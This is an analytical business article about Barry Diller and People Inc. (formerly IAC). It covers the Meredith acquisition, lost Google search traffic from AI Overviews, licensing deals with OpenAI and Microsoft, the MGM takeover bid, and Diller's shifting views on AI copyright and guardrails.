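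Vogel ran the merged company. Joey Levin, then IAC's chief executive, credited Vogel and the Dotdash team with conceiving the deal. In the 2026 letter, Diller calls focusing on publishing "a contrarian move," made when other internet businesses had become more expensive and there were fewer opportunities. Diller backed Vogel's plan with IAC's money and later reorganized all of IAC around it.

IAC planned to do for Meredith's famous titles what Dotdash had done for About.com's articles. Meredith earned most of its revenue from sources such as subscriptions and licensing, while Dotdash depended on advertising and online shopping. Both relied more on search than on social media for traffic. In 2021, Axios saw some advantage in this, because new limits on tracking people across websites were making social media advertising harder.

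When the merger closed, IAC (2021) forecast that the digital side would produce more than $450 million of Adjusted EBITDA in 2023. IAC calculates this measure by taking operating income, which is profit before interest and tax, and adding back share-based pay, depreciation, write-downs of acquired assets and, for this forecast, merger expenses. The result is roughly what the sites earn from day to day. It leaves out interest on the $1.6 billion of debt, and severance and other merger costs that the company had to pay.

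The digital business missed the forecast by a wide margin. Even in late 2025, after two years of rising digital revenue, the company expected only $325 million to $340 million for the year from the whole publisher, including print, according to Quartr's *People Incorporated (PPLI) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. The digital figure cannot have been much higher, since it was within a few million dollars of the companywide figure in the third quarter. AI answers in Google Search do not explain the miss, because Google did not introduce them to the general public until May 2024. A weak advertising market in 2022 and the difficulty of moving Meredith's sites to Dotdash's system are more likely causes. Vogel has also said that Google was already sending publishers less traffic as the pandemic ended.

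### AI answers in Google Search

Google's AI Overviews are AI-generated summaries that appear above the usual list of links. Someone roasting a chicken may now read the time and temperature there without clicking a link. The site that published the recipe then gets no visit and shows no ads, although Google may have drawn on its article for the answer.

Dotdash Meredith, which became People Inc. in July 2025, was especially exposed because so many of its articles answer simple questions. Vogel said in AdExchanger's *People Inc. Has A New Name* that AI Overviews appeared on about 35 percent of the search terms relevant to its content in early 2025 and about 55 percent the next quarter. *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the proportion was 82 percent by the third quarter of 2026. A Japanese trade report, *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に* (久遠, 2026),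 gives 90 percent and says the company's search traffic from Google had fallen 70 percent in two years.

Search supplied 60 to 65 percent of traffic when IAC bought Meredith, according to Briefly's *How People Inc. is prioritizing traffic and revenue diversification*, and its share was falling before AI Overviews existed. The table combines AdExchanger's and Rijo's counts of visits to the company's main sites with Google's share of traffic. The share in the last row comes from Ponsford (2025), *AI cannot replace human insight and inspiration, says People Inc tech chief*. The last two columns are calculated by multiplying these figures.

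| Quarter | Visits (billions) | Google Search's share | From Google Search (billions) | From elsewhere (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 1.99 | 52% | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Q2 2025 | 2.20 | 28% | 0.62 | 1.58 |
| Q3 2025 | 2.17 | 24% | 0.52 | 1.65 |

Until the middle of 2025, People Inc. gained more readers from other sources than it lost from Google Search. Its chief innovation officer told Ponsford that the new readers came through email, social media and direct visits. But the company also counts Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, as a source other than search, so some of the replacement traffic still came from Google.

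At a conference in September 2025, Vogel called Google "the worst guy" among AI companies, objecting that it uses the same crawler for search and for AI answers (Roberts, 2025, *Google's AI is the 'worst' for stealing content, says People CEO*). People Inc. uses Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, to block nearly all other AI crawlers except those of OpenAI, which pays for a licence. This gives AI companies that want the articles a reason to negotiate. But blocking Google's crawler would also remove People Inc.'s pages from ordinary search results, and Google still accounted for 25 to 30 percent of its visits. Nearly a year later, People Inc. was still letting Google's crawler in, according to Digiday's *People Inc. CEO* (2026).

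Google declined to comment on Vogel's remarks. A month earlier, its head of search, Liz Reid, had written that the total number of clicks from Google to websites was fairly stable and that people were going more often to forums and videos. Total clicks could be stable even if recipe and health sites were losing most of their visitors, so Reid's claim doesn't answer People Inc.'s complaint. It also doesn't address the single crawler. Vogel's argument is stronger there, because a publisher can hardly bargain over AI answers if refusing them means leaving search.

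People Inc. has also sued Google, following rulings that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising technology. The company expected to spend up to $15 million on the case in 2026 and to see it resolved in 2027, according to AdExchanger's *People Inc. Looks Inward For Growth As Its Search Traffic Downsizes*. Diller and Vogel both spoke hopefully of the damages the company might win.

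### The 2026 letter and the 2026 results

In his April 2026 letter, Diller told shareholders that the publisher was thriving. Digital revenue had grown for ten straight quarters, and he said the company had "recognized the coming reality of zero search traffic years ago." A week later he said about two-thirds of the traffic from Google was gone. He told investors, "I've said for a decade and more that we all are serfs" on Google's property, but said the company now had its own traffic and was "not dependent on anyone else."

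The claim of foresight is partly fair. Vogel dates the change of strategy to about the beginning of 2023, well before AI Overviews but a year after IAC spent $2.7 billion on a publisher that got most of its online readers from search.

The letter gave no figure for visits. In the quarter whose revenue growth Diller celebrated, visits to the main sites were 17 percent lower than a year earlier. Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* had reported a 6 percent decline for the third quarter of 2025, and the decline reached 26 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

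Digital revenue nevertheless grew for a twelfth straight quarter, by 2 percent to $288.5 million, according to Rijo's account of the results the company released on November 2. Digital advertising fell 8 percent, while licensing rose 49 percent to $52.7 million. Licensing revenue comes from Apple News, AI companies and other partners that use the articles elsewhere. The percentages imply that it grew by about $17 million, while digital revenue as a whole grew by only $5 million. Without the additional licensing income, digital revenue would have fallen about 4 percent.

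Visits fell by about 560 million from the year before. This is more than the 520 million or so that Google Search had supplied in the third quarter of 2025, so visits from other sources must have fallen as well. Google Discover may account for some of that decline. The company mainly blamed AI-based search and "content discovery," which could include Discover. Diller's statement in May that the company had its own traffic and depended on nobody else looks too optimistic.

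Advertising revenue fell 8 percent while visits fell 26 percent, so advertising revenue per visit rose by about a quarter. Some of this increase probably came from D/Cipher, the company's system for matching ads to the subject of an article. D/Cipher also sells ads on other publishers' sites, so not all of the increase came from People Inc.'s own readers. By 久遠's count, 43 percent of digital revenue no longer depended on visits. The remaining $164 million works out at about ten cents for each visit to the main sites.

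Licensing doesn't make the company independent either. Apple or an AI company can decline to renew a contract, as Google did with Ask.com, and readers on other companies' platforms earn the company less. In the second quarter of 2025, People Inc. had nearly seven times as many views elsewhere as visits to its main sites, but those views produced only 36 percent of its digital revenue. Print still brought in $127.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, but that was down 16 percent, and the company was cutting 195 jobs.

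Diller wants to sell products instead of lending brand names to others, a plan he calls "inversion." Southern Living, for example, already sells plans for the kind of house it features and is to have its own sweet tea. He counted 19 such projects in April and said he would be "giantly disappointed" if none became a substantial business. Their prospects are uncertain, since a publisher may not have the skills needed to sell tea.

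### MGM and the new name

Diller also responded to changing technology by investing in a physical business. In August 2020, when the pandemic had emptied Las Vegas, IAC bought 12 percent of the casino company MGM Resorts for about $1 billion. Diller writes that IAC was looking for businesses that technology could not cut out of the market, and that no technology was going to stop people from visiting a resort. He described the publisher and the casinos together as "a perfect hedge." By April 2026, IAC owned 26 percent of MGM.

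A hedge is an investment that should do well when another does badly. MGM gives Diller some protection against AI summaries, which cannot replace a weekend in Las Vegas. But MGM's shares can fall for many other reasons, and they fell in the third quarter of 2026 while visits to the websites were also dropping. Diller's company recorded a paper loss of $1.12 billion on its MGM stake, the main reason for its net loss of $687.5 million.

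IAC changed its name to People Incorporated because it had decided to concentrate on these two assets. Diller wrote that moving the necessary IAC staff into the publisher would greatly reduce overhead. The company had agreed in March to sell Care.com, which helps families find caregivers, and later explored a sale of The Daily Beast, according to Axios' *Scoop*. By September, People Incorporated (2026) listed Vogel as chief executive of the whole company. Diller remained in charge of the MGM investment.

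On June 1, three days before the new name took effect, Diller's company offered $48.30 a share for the roughly 74 percent of MGM it did not own. The offer valued MGM at about $18 billion, according to *MGM Resorts Considering Bid for People Inc* (Manfredi, 2026). The purchase would have been very large for a company whose publishing business had revenue of about $410 million a quarter, and it would have made People Incorporated mainly a casino operator.

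Diller withdrew the offer on September 23. "We didn't feel the mix was coming together," he said, without explaining what was missing. *Barry Diller's People Inc. Withdraws MGM Resorts Takeover Bid* (Manfredi, 2026) reported that People Inc. was keeping its stake, by then 27 percent, and remained interested in a deal. MGM's shares fell 8 percent in late trading, according to KSL's *Barry Diller's People withdraws bid for MGM Resorts*. MGM Resorts International (2026) said its board was committed to staying independent.

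The next day the Wall Street Journal reported that MGM was considering a bid for People Incorporated. Buying the company would let MGM take back more than a quarter of its own shares, along with a publisher it might not want. Diller would be hard to overrule because his family may now hold about 46 percent of the votes, up from 42 percent. That estimate assumes that the family has kept all its super-voting shares and that People Incorporated now has only about 75 million shares, as its third-quarter loss per share implies.

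On October 28 the two companies amended their agreement on how People Incorporated votes its MGM shares, according to Reuters' *MGM Resorts amends voting agreement after People Inc withdraws takeover proposal* (2026). People Incorporated accepted a limit on its stake and agreed to support MGM's board on a sale, subject to conditions. If MGM buys back shares, People Incorporated's percentage will rise without breaching the limit, according to Tupikova's *MGM Resorts Caps People Inc. Stake in Amended Voting Agreement* (2026). By early December neither company had announced another bid.

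## How Diller came to speak on generative AI

Diller began telling publishers to sue AI companies in April 2023, more than a year before Google began showing AI answers to the general public. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, sat on Expedia's board and had shown him ChatGPT before its release.

### Altman at Expedia

Expedia elected Altman to its board on September 10, 2019, adding a twelfth seat, according to a company filing that GeekWire reprinted. Altman had left the startup investor Y Combinator that year to run OpenAI. Microsoft, which had launched Expedia in the 1990s, had just invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

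Altman later joined Diller on stage at an internal Expedia event and asked ChatGPT how Diller and Diane von Furstenberg became a couple. ChatGPT wrote six paragraphs that Diller called "extremely creative, somewhat salacious." Diller told Expedia's business partners in Seattle in May 2023 that the people watching were "struck dumb by it, and scared by it," GeekWire reported.

At the same conference, Diller said that knowing Altman had given Expedia a head start. Skift's *Barry Diller Says Expedia Has AI Edge With OpenAI CEO* reports that he placed the demonstration months before ChatGPT's release. Travel Weekly's *Expedia Group is deploying ChatGPT early, often and widely* dates it to November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so the lead may have been only a few weeks. Expedia moved quickly, releasing a plug-in in the spring of 2023 that let people search for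 trips inside ChatGPT, then adding a ChatGPT-based trip planner to its own app. But any advantage it had was small, since Kayak, which belongs to Expedia's largest rival, was in the same first group of plug-ins without having Altman on its board.

Altman resigned from Expedia's board effective June 1, 2023. According to a company filing reported by GeekWire, he wanted to concentrate on other business interests and had no disagreement with Expedia. By then Diller, Expedia's chairman, had spent almost two months urging publishers to sue OpenAI.

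### Aereo

Diller had been on the other side of a copyright dispute ten years earlier. In 2012 IAC led a $20.5 million investment in Aereo, a service that streamed local television stations over the internet for about $8 a month. Cable companies pay stations for permission to carry their broadcasts, but Aereo paid nothing. Its engineers had designed the system around a gap they saw in the law.

Copyright owners control public performances of their work, but anyone may watch a broadcast at home. Aereo kept thousands of tiny antennas in each city it served. When a subscriber chose a program, the system assigned them one antenna, made a separate copy and streamed it only to them. Aereo therefore argued that it was renting out equipment for private viewing. The broadcasters that sued it included ABC and Fox, where Diller had built his reputation.

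The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Aereo in June 2014, in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*. The majority held that Aereo was performing the programs publicly because it closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976. It reasoned that subscribers could not see the separate antennas and would not have cared about them. The dissenters thought that the subscribers, who chose the programs, were the ones performing them. Aereo filed for bankruptcy that November.

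Diller's support for Aereo is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2023. Broadcasters had complained that a technology company was taking their work without payment and endangering the money that produced it, which is very close to his complaint about AI. The one real difference is that Aereo threatened one source of broadcasters' income, while AI answers can take away a publisher's audience. Aereo's customers still watched the whole program, including the advertisements, and could have picked it up free with their own antennas. Still, Diller was backing a distributor in 2012 and owned a large publisher by 2023, and his view of copyright shifted in line with his interests.

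### Three appearances in 2023

Diller made his first public call for lawsuits on April 10, at a media conference held by the news site Semafor. ChatGPT's training material ended in 2021 at the time, and he expected the threat to grow once the chatbot had current information. He wanted publishers to jointly bar AI companies from scraping (automatically copying) their sites until there was "some avenue towards payment." Otherwise, he said, "all will be lost." *Billionaire mogul Barry Diller has some advice for the media about A.I* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he had come "very, very close" to taking action himself.

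His main evidence was the early internet, when publishers gave their work away. At a conference on investigative journalism in London in May, he expanded on this, saying that free news had brought The New York Times close to bankruptcy until paywalls rescued it, and that AI could be "even more destructive." *Barry Diller joins News Corp and Axel Springer to fight ‘destructive’ AI* (Ponsford, 2023) reported that Diller was now working with those two publishers and was prepared to sue and to seek a change in copyright law.

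Yet in the same interview Diller praised Altman, whose company he was threatening. He said Altman understood the dangers and could still "pull the plug," and that "you couldn't make up a better steward." That same week he had credited Altman with helping Expedia. In November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days, which showed that control of the company was less settled than Diller had supposed.

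The third appearance was on the CBS program *Face the Nation* on July 16, when Hollywood's writers and actors were both on strike, partly over AI. Diller was more worried by the strike than by the technology. He wanted a settlement by September 1 and predicted that a longer strike would leave too few programs to keep subscribers paying. In the interview, summarized in *Barry Diller calls A.I. ‘overhyped to death’* (Mollman, 2023), he said that AI was overhyped, that writers would "get assisted, not replaced," and that most performers were safe too. His reason, quoted in Film Stories, was that a machine could take in enough text to sound like Shakespeare, but the result was "not original Shakespeare."

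He nevertheless called the effect on publishing "long-term catastrophic." The two opinions are compatible because a studio needs a script for a film that people will pay to see, while an AI answer about roasting a chicken can hurt a publisher if it is good enough that readers don't click through to the recipe.

Diller's reassurance to actors was weaker. Their union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and reuse the scans forever. The studios denied this and said their proposal covered only the film for which an actor had been hired. Either way, actors feared that companies would reuse their work without paying them again, and Diller was making the same objection on behalf of publishers.

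### The argument and fair use

Put together, the 2023 statements amount to this argument:

1. AI companies copy published work to build their systems.
2. The systems answer people's questions in place of that work, so fewer people visit the publisher.
3. Publishers need income from their work to pay for more of it.
4. AI companies will not share enough of their revenue while they can take the work free.
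5. Publishers must therefore sue or get the law changed.

The second premise was a forecast in 2023, and People Inc.'s later loss of search traffic supports it, though Google caused more of that loss than OpenAI did. The fourth premise was about bargaining power. Microsoft and OpenAI had both signaled that they might share revenue with publishers, but Diller was unimpressed. "So, what percent of zero would you like today?" he asked, as quoted in The Decoder's *Publishers join forces to demand billions in royalties from chatbot providers* (2023).

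Whether publishers can win in court depends largely on fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more willing to excuse a "transformative" use, one that serves a new purpose. In 2015, for example, an appeals court let Google scan millions of books to make them searchable, because Google showed readers only short extracts.

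Diller sometimes confused the term "fair use" with copyright. In July he said that publishers had to "protect fair use," then explained that he meant protecting copyright. Fair use is an exception to copyright, so he needed the courts to narrow it. He had been clearer in London, where he said that the basis of fair use had to be redefined to deal with "an unfair machine that knows no bounds."

The AI companies reply that training is transformative because their systems analyze articles to learn patterns of language and information, and ordinarily produce new text instead of republishing the articles. Technology executives also told Smith (2023), in *Publishers want billions, not millions, from AI*, that language models were extremely expensive to run and that there were no profits to share. This was a reason for paying publishers less, but it has little bearing on whether the companies needed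 permission.

Copyright poses a harder problem for Diller because it covers an article's wording but not its facts. An AI company may not be able to copy a whole recipe page, but no one owns the fact that a chicken of a certain size takes 90 minutes to cook. Much of what Diller's publisher sells is practical information like this. Even a clear victory in the dispute over AI training might not stop a chatbot from answering such questions in its own words, using facts from a free source or one the AI company had paid for.

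The first American rulings on AI training came in 2025 and reached different results. A judge in Delaware rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, which had copied legal summaries from Westlaw to build a competing research tool. Two judges in California accepted the defense for Anthropic's and Meta's training on books, though one of them warned that training would often be illegal if the output flooded the market for the originals. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on the question.

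### The coalition and the OpenAI licence

By July 2023, IAC was close to forming a coalition with The New York Times, News Corp and Axel Springer that might sue and would press for legislation. Joey Levin, then IAC's chief executive, did much of the organizing. He told Smith that search engines were designed to find the best of the internet and generative AI was designed "to steal the best of the internet." He feared that Google would recommend a bottle of Malbec itself instead of sending people to a Food & Wine review. IAC had correctly identified this danger ten months before the general release of AI Overviews, but it had not identified a way to avoid it.

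According to Smith, technology companies hoped payments in the tens of millions of dollars would be enough, as when Facebook had reportedly paid the Times over $20 million a year and The Washington Post $15 million. But the publishers wanted billions across the industry.

The coalition soon lost its most important member, the New York Times. On August 13, Semafor's *New York Times drops out of AI coalition* (2023) called the paper's decision a major blow to Diller. News Corp still described itself as part of the group that month and said its negotiations were well underway, according to Digiday's *Publishers push for negotiations with generative AI companies*. It signed its own agreement with OpenAI in May 2024, five months after Axel Springer did. The Times followed Diller's advice without him and sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023.

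A joint refusal was always going to be difficult, because an AI company can do without any one publisher, so the first to sign gets paid while the rest are still refusing. The Associated Press had already licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023. American antitrust law also limits competitors' ability to set terms together, and Congress had not passed a proposed exemption for news publishers.

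IAC also took its case to the US Copyright Office, which opened an inquiry into AI and copyright in August 2023. In a draft report in May 2025, the office concluded that some training would qualify as fair use, but that using large amounts of copyrighted work to produce competing material went beyond what courts had allowed.

By then Diller's publisher, Dotdash Meredith, had made its own agreement. In May 2024 it licensed its articles to OpenAI, which could train on them and display their content in ChatGPT with links. OpenAI also agreed to help develop D/Cipher, the publisher's advertising system. OpenAI pays at least $16 million a year for the licence, or about 1 percent of the publisher's revenue.

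The $16 million licence was consistent with Diller's argument. In April 2023 he had demanded that AI companies stop using articles only until publishers had some way to be paid, and the licence provided one. It also gave publishers evidence of a market for such permission. The Copyright Office thought that such a market should count against fair use where licences are available, although the California judges disagreed.

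But Diller had also said that publishing needed a business model that could pay professionals to produce the work, and 1 percent of revenue is far too little for that. The licence established the principle he wanted, but the amount was in the range that technology companies had hoped to pay in 2023. Diller's publisher had accepted the deal alone, after he had called for a "mass position." People Inc. has since added a licensing deal with Microsoft.

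Soon after the OpenAI deal, PhocusWire noted the contrast between Diller's warnings about AI and his companies' use of it. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Diller could use ChatGPT to sell hotel rooms through Expedia and still believe that OpenAI should pay for articles. But since his companies were both customers and suppliers of OpenAI, he had good reasons to prefer a settlement to a long lawsuit.

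### From copyright to guardrails

Diller's later remarks range well beyond publishing. In a 2024 Financial Times interview that the NZ Herald republished, he said he had realized how easily AI or other competitors could cut his companies out of their markets, the fear that helped lead him to casinos. He has been more confident about travel, which he told a San Diego conference "cannot be disintermediated," according to Travel Weekly's *Barry Diller on Google, AI and the future of travel search*. That is true of the trip itself but less obviously true of Expedia, an intermediary that an AI assistant could bypass by booking directly with a hotel.

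He was more careful on this point in February 2026, at an investors' conference in Los Angeles. Upfront Ventures' *2026 Upfront Summit Live Blog* (2026), the host's notes on the event, reports that he hoped Expedia would become one of the most powerful uses of AI but called its position defensible only "for a period of time." He thought AI companies were raising far more money than their revenue could justify, saying, "It don't math." He also said that there had been "no real risks in the last revolution," which is odd because he had spent 2023 describing the destruction that the internet brought to newspapers.

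His view of AI's effect on Hollywood may have wavered. The film website Mad Cornish Projectionist quotes him as saying, "I don't think you're going to need anyone." That one sentence is weak evidence that he changed his mind, and by the 2026 conference he was again saying that AI was unlikely to replace films or longer television programs, though it might affect some short formats.

On May 5, 2026, Diller spoke at The Wall Street Journal's Future of Everything festival. TheWrap's *Barry Diller Declares He’d ‘Absolutely’ Buy CNN If Given the Chance* reported that he also offered to buy CNN that night. TechCrunch reported the next day that he considered Altman sincere but thought "trust is irrelevant," because what AI does surprises even the people making it. He believed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or outperform people at nearly any intellectual task, was close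 and needed guardrails.

This is a marked change from 2023, when he based his reassurance about OpenAI on Altman's character and supposed power to switch the technology off. The newer position is more sensible, because good intentions offer little protection if the makers cannot predict what a system will do. His forecast about AGI deserves less weight, since he has no technical background. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark at another Expedia conference, reported by PhocusWire, that AI would never overtake humans. He may have meant that people would stay in charge of systems more capable than themselves, but that would depend heavily on the guardrails.

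Diller did not specify what they should be, who should impose them or what should happen to a company that ignored them. He had been more specific about copyright, naming the law he wanted changed and the payment he wanted in return. He had come closest to a general view of regulation on PBS's *Firing Line* in February 2023, when he said of Google and Facebook that companies with great market power needed "real regulation" but that the government should not break them up. He was talking about companies that abuse their power over competitors and customers, and rules against such abuse would not necessarily restrain an AI system that surprises its builders.
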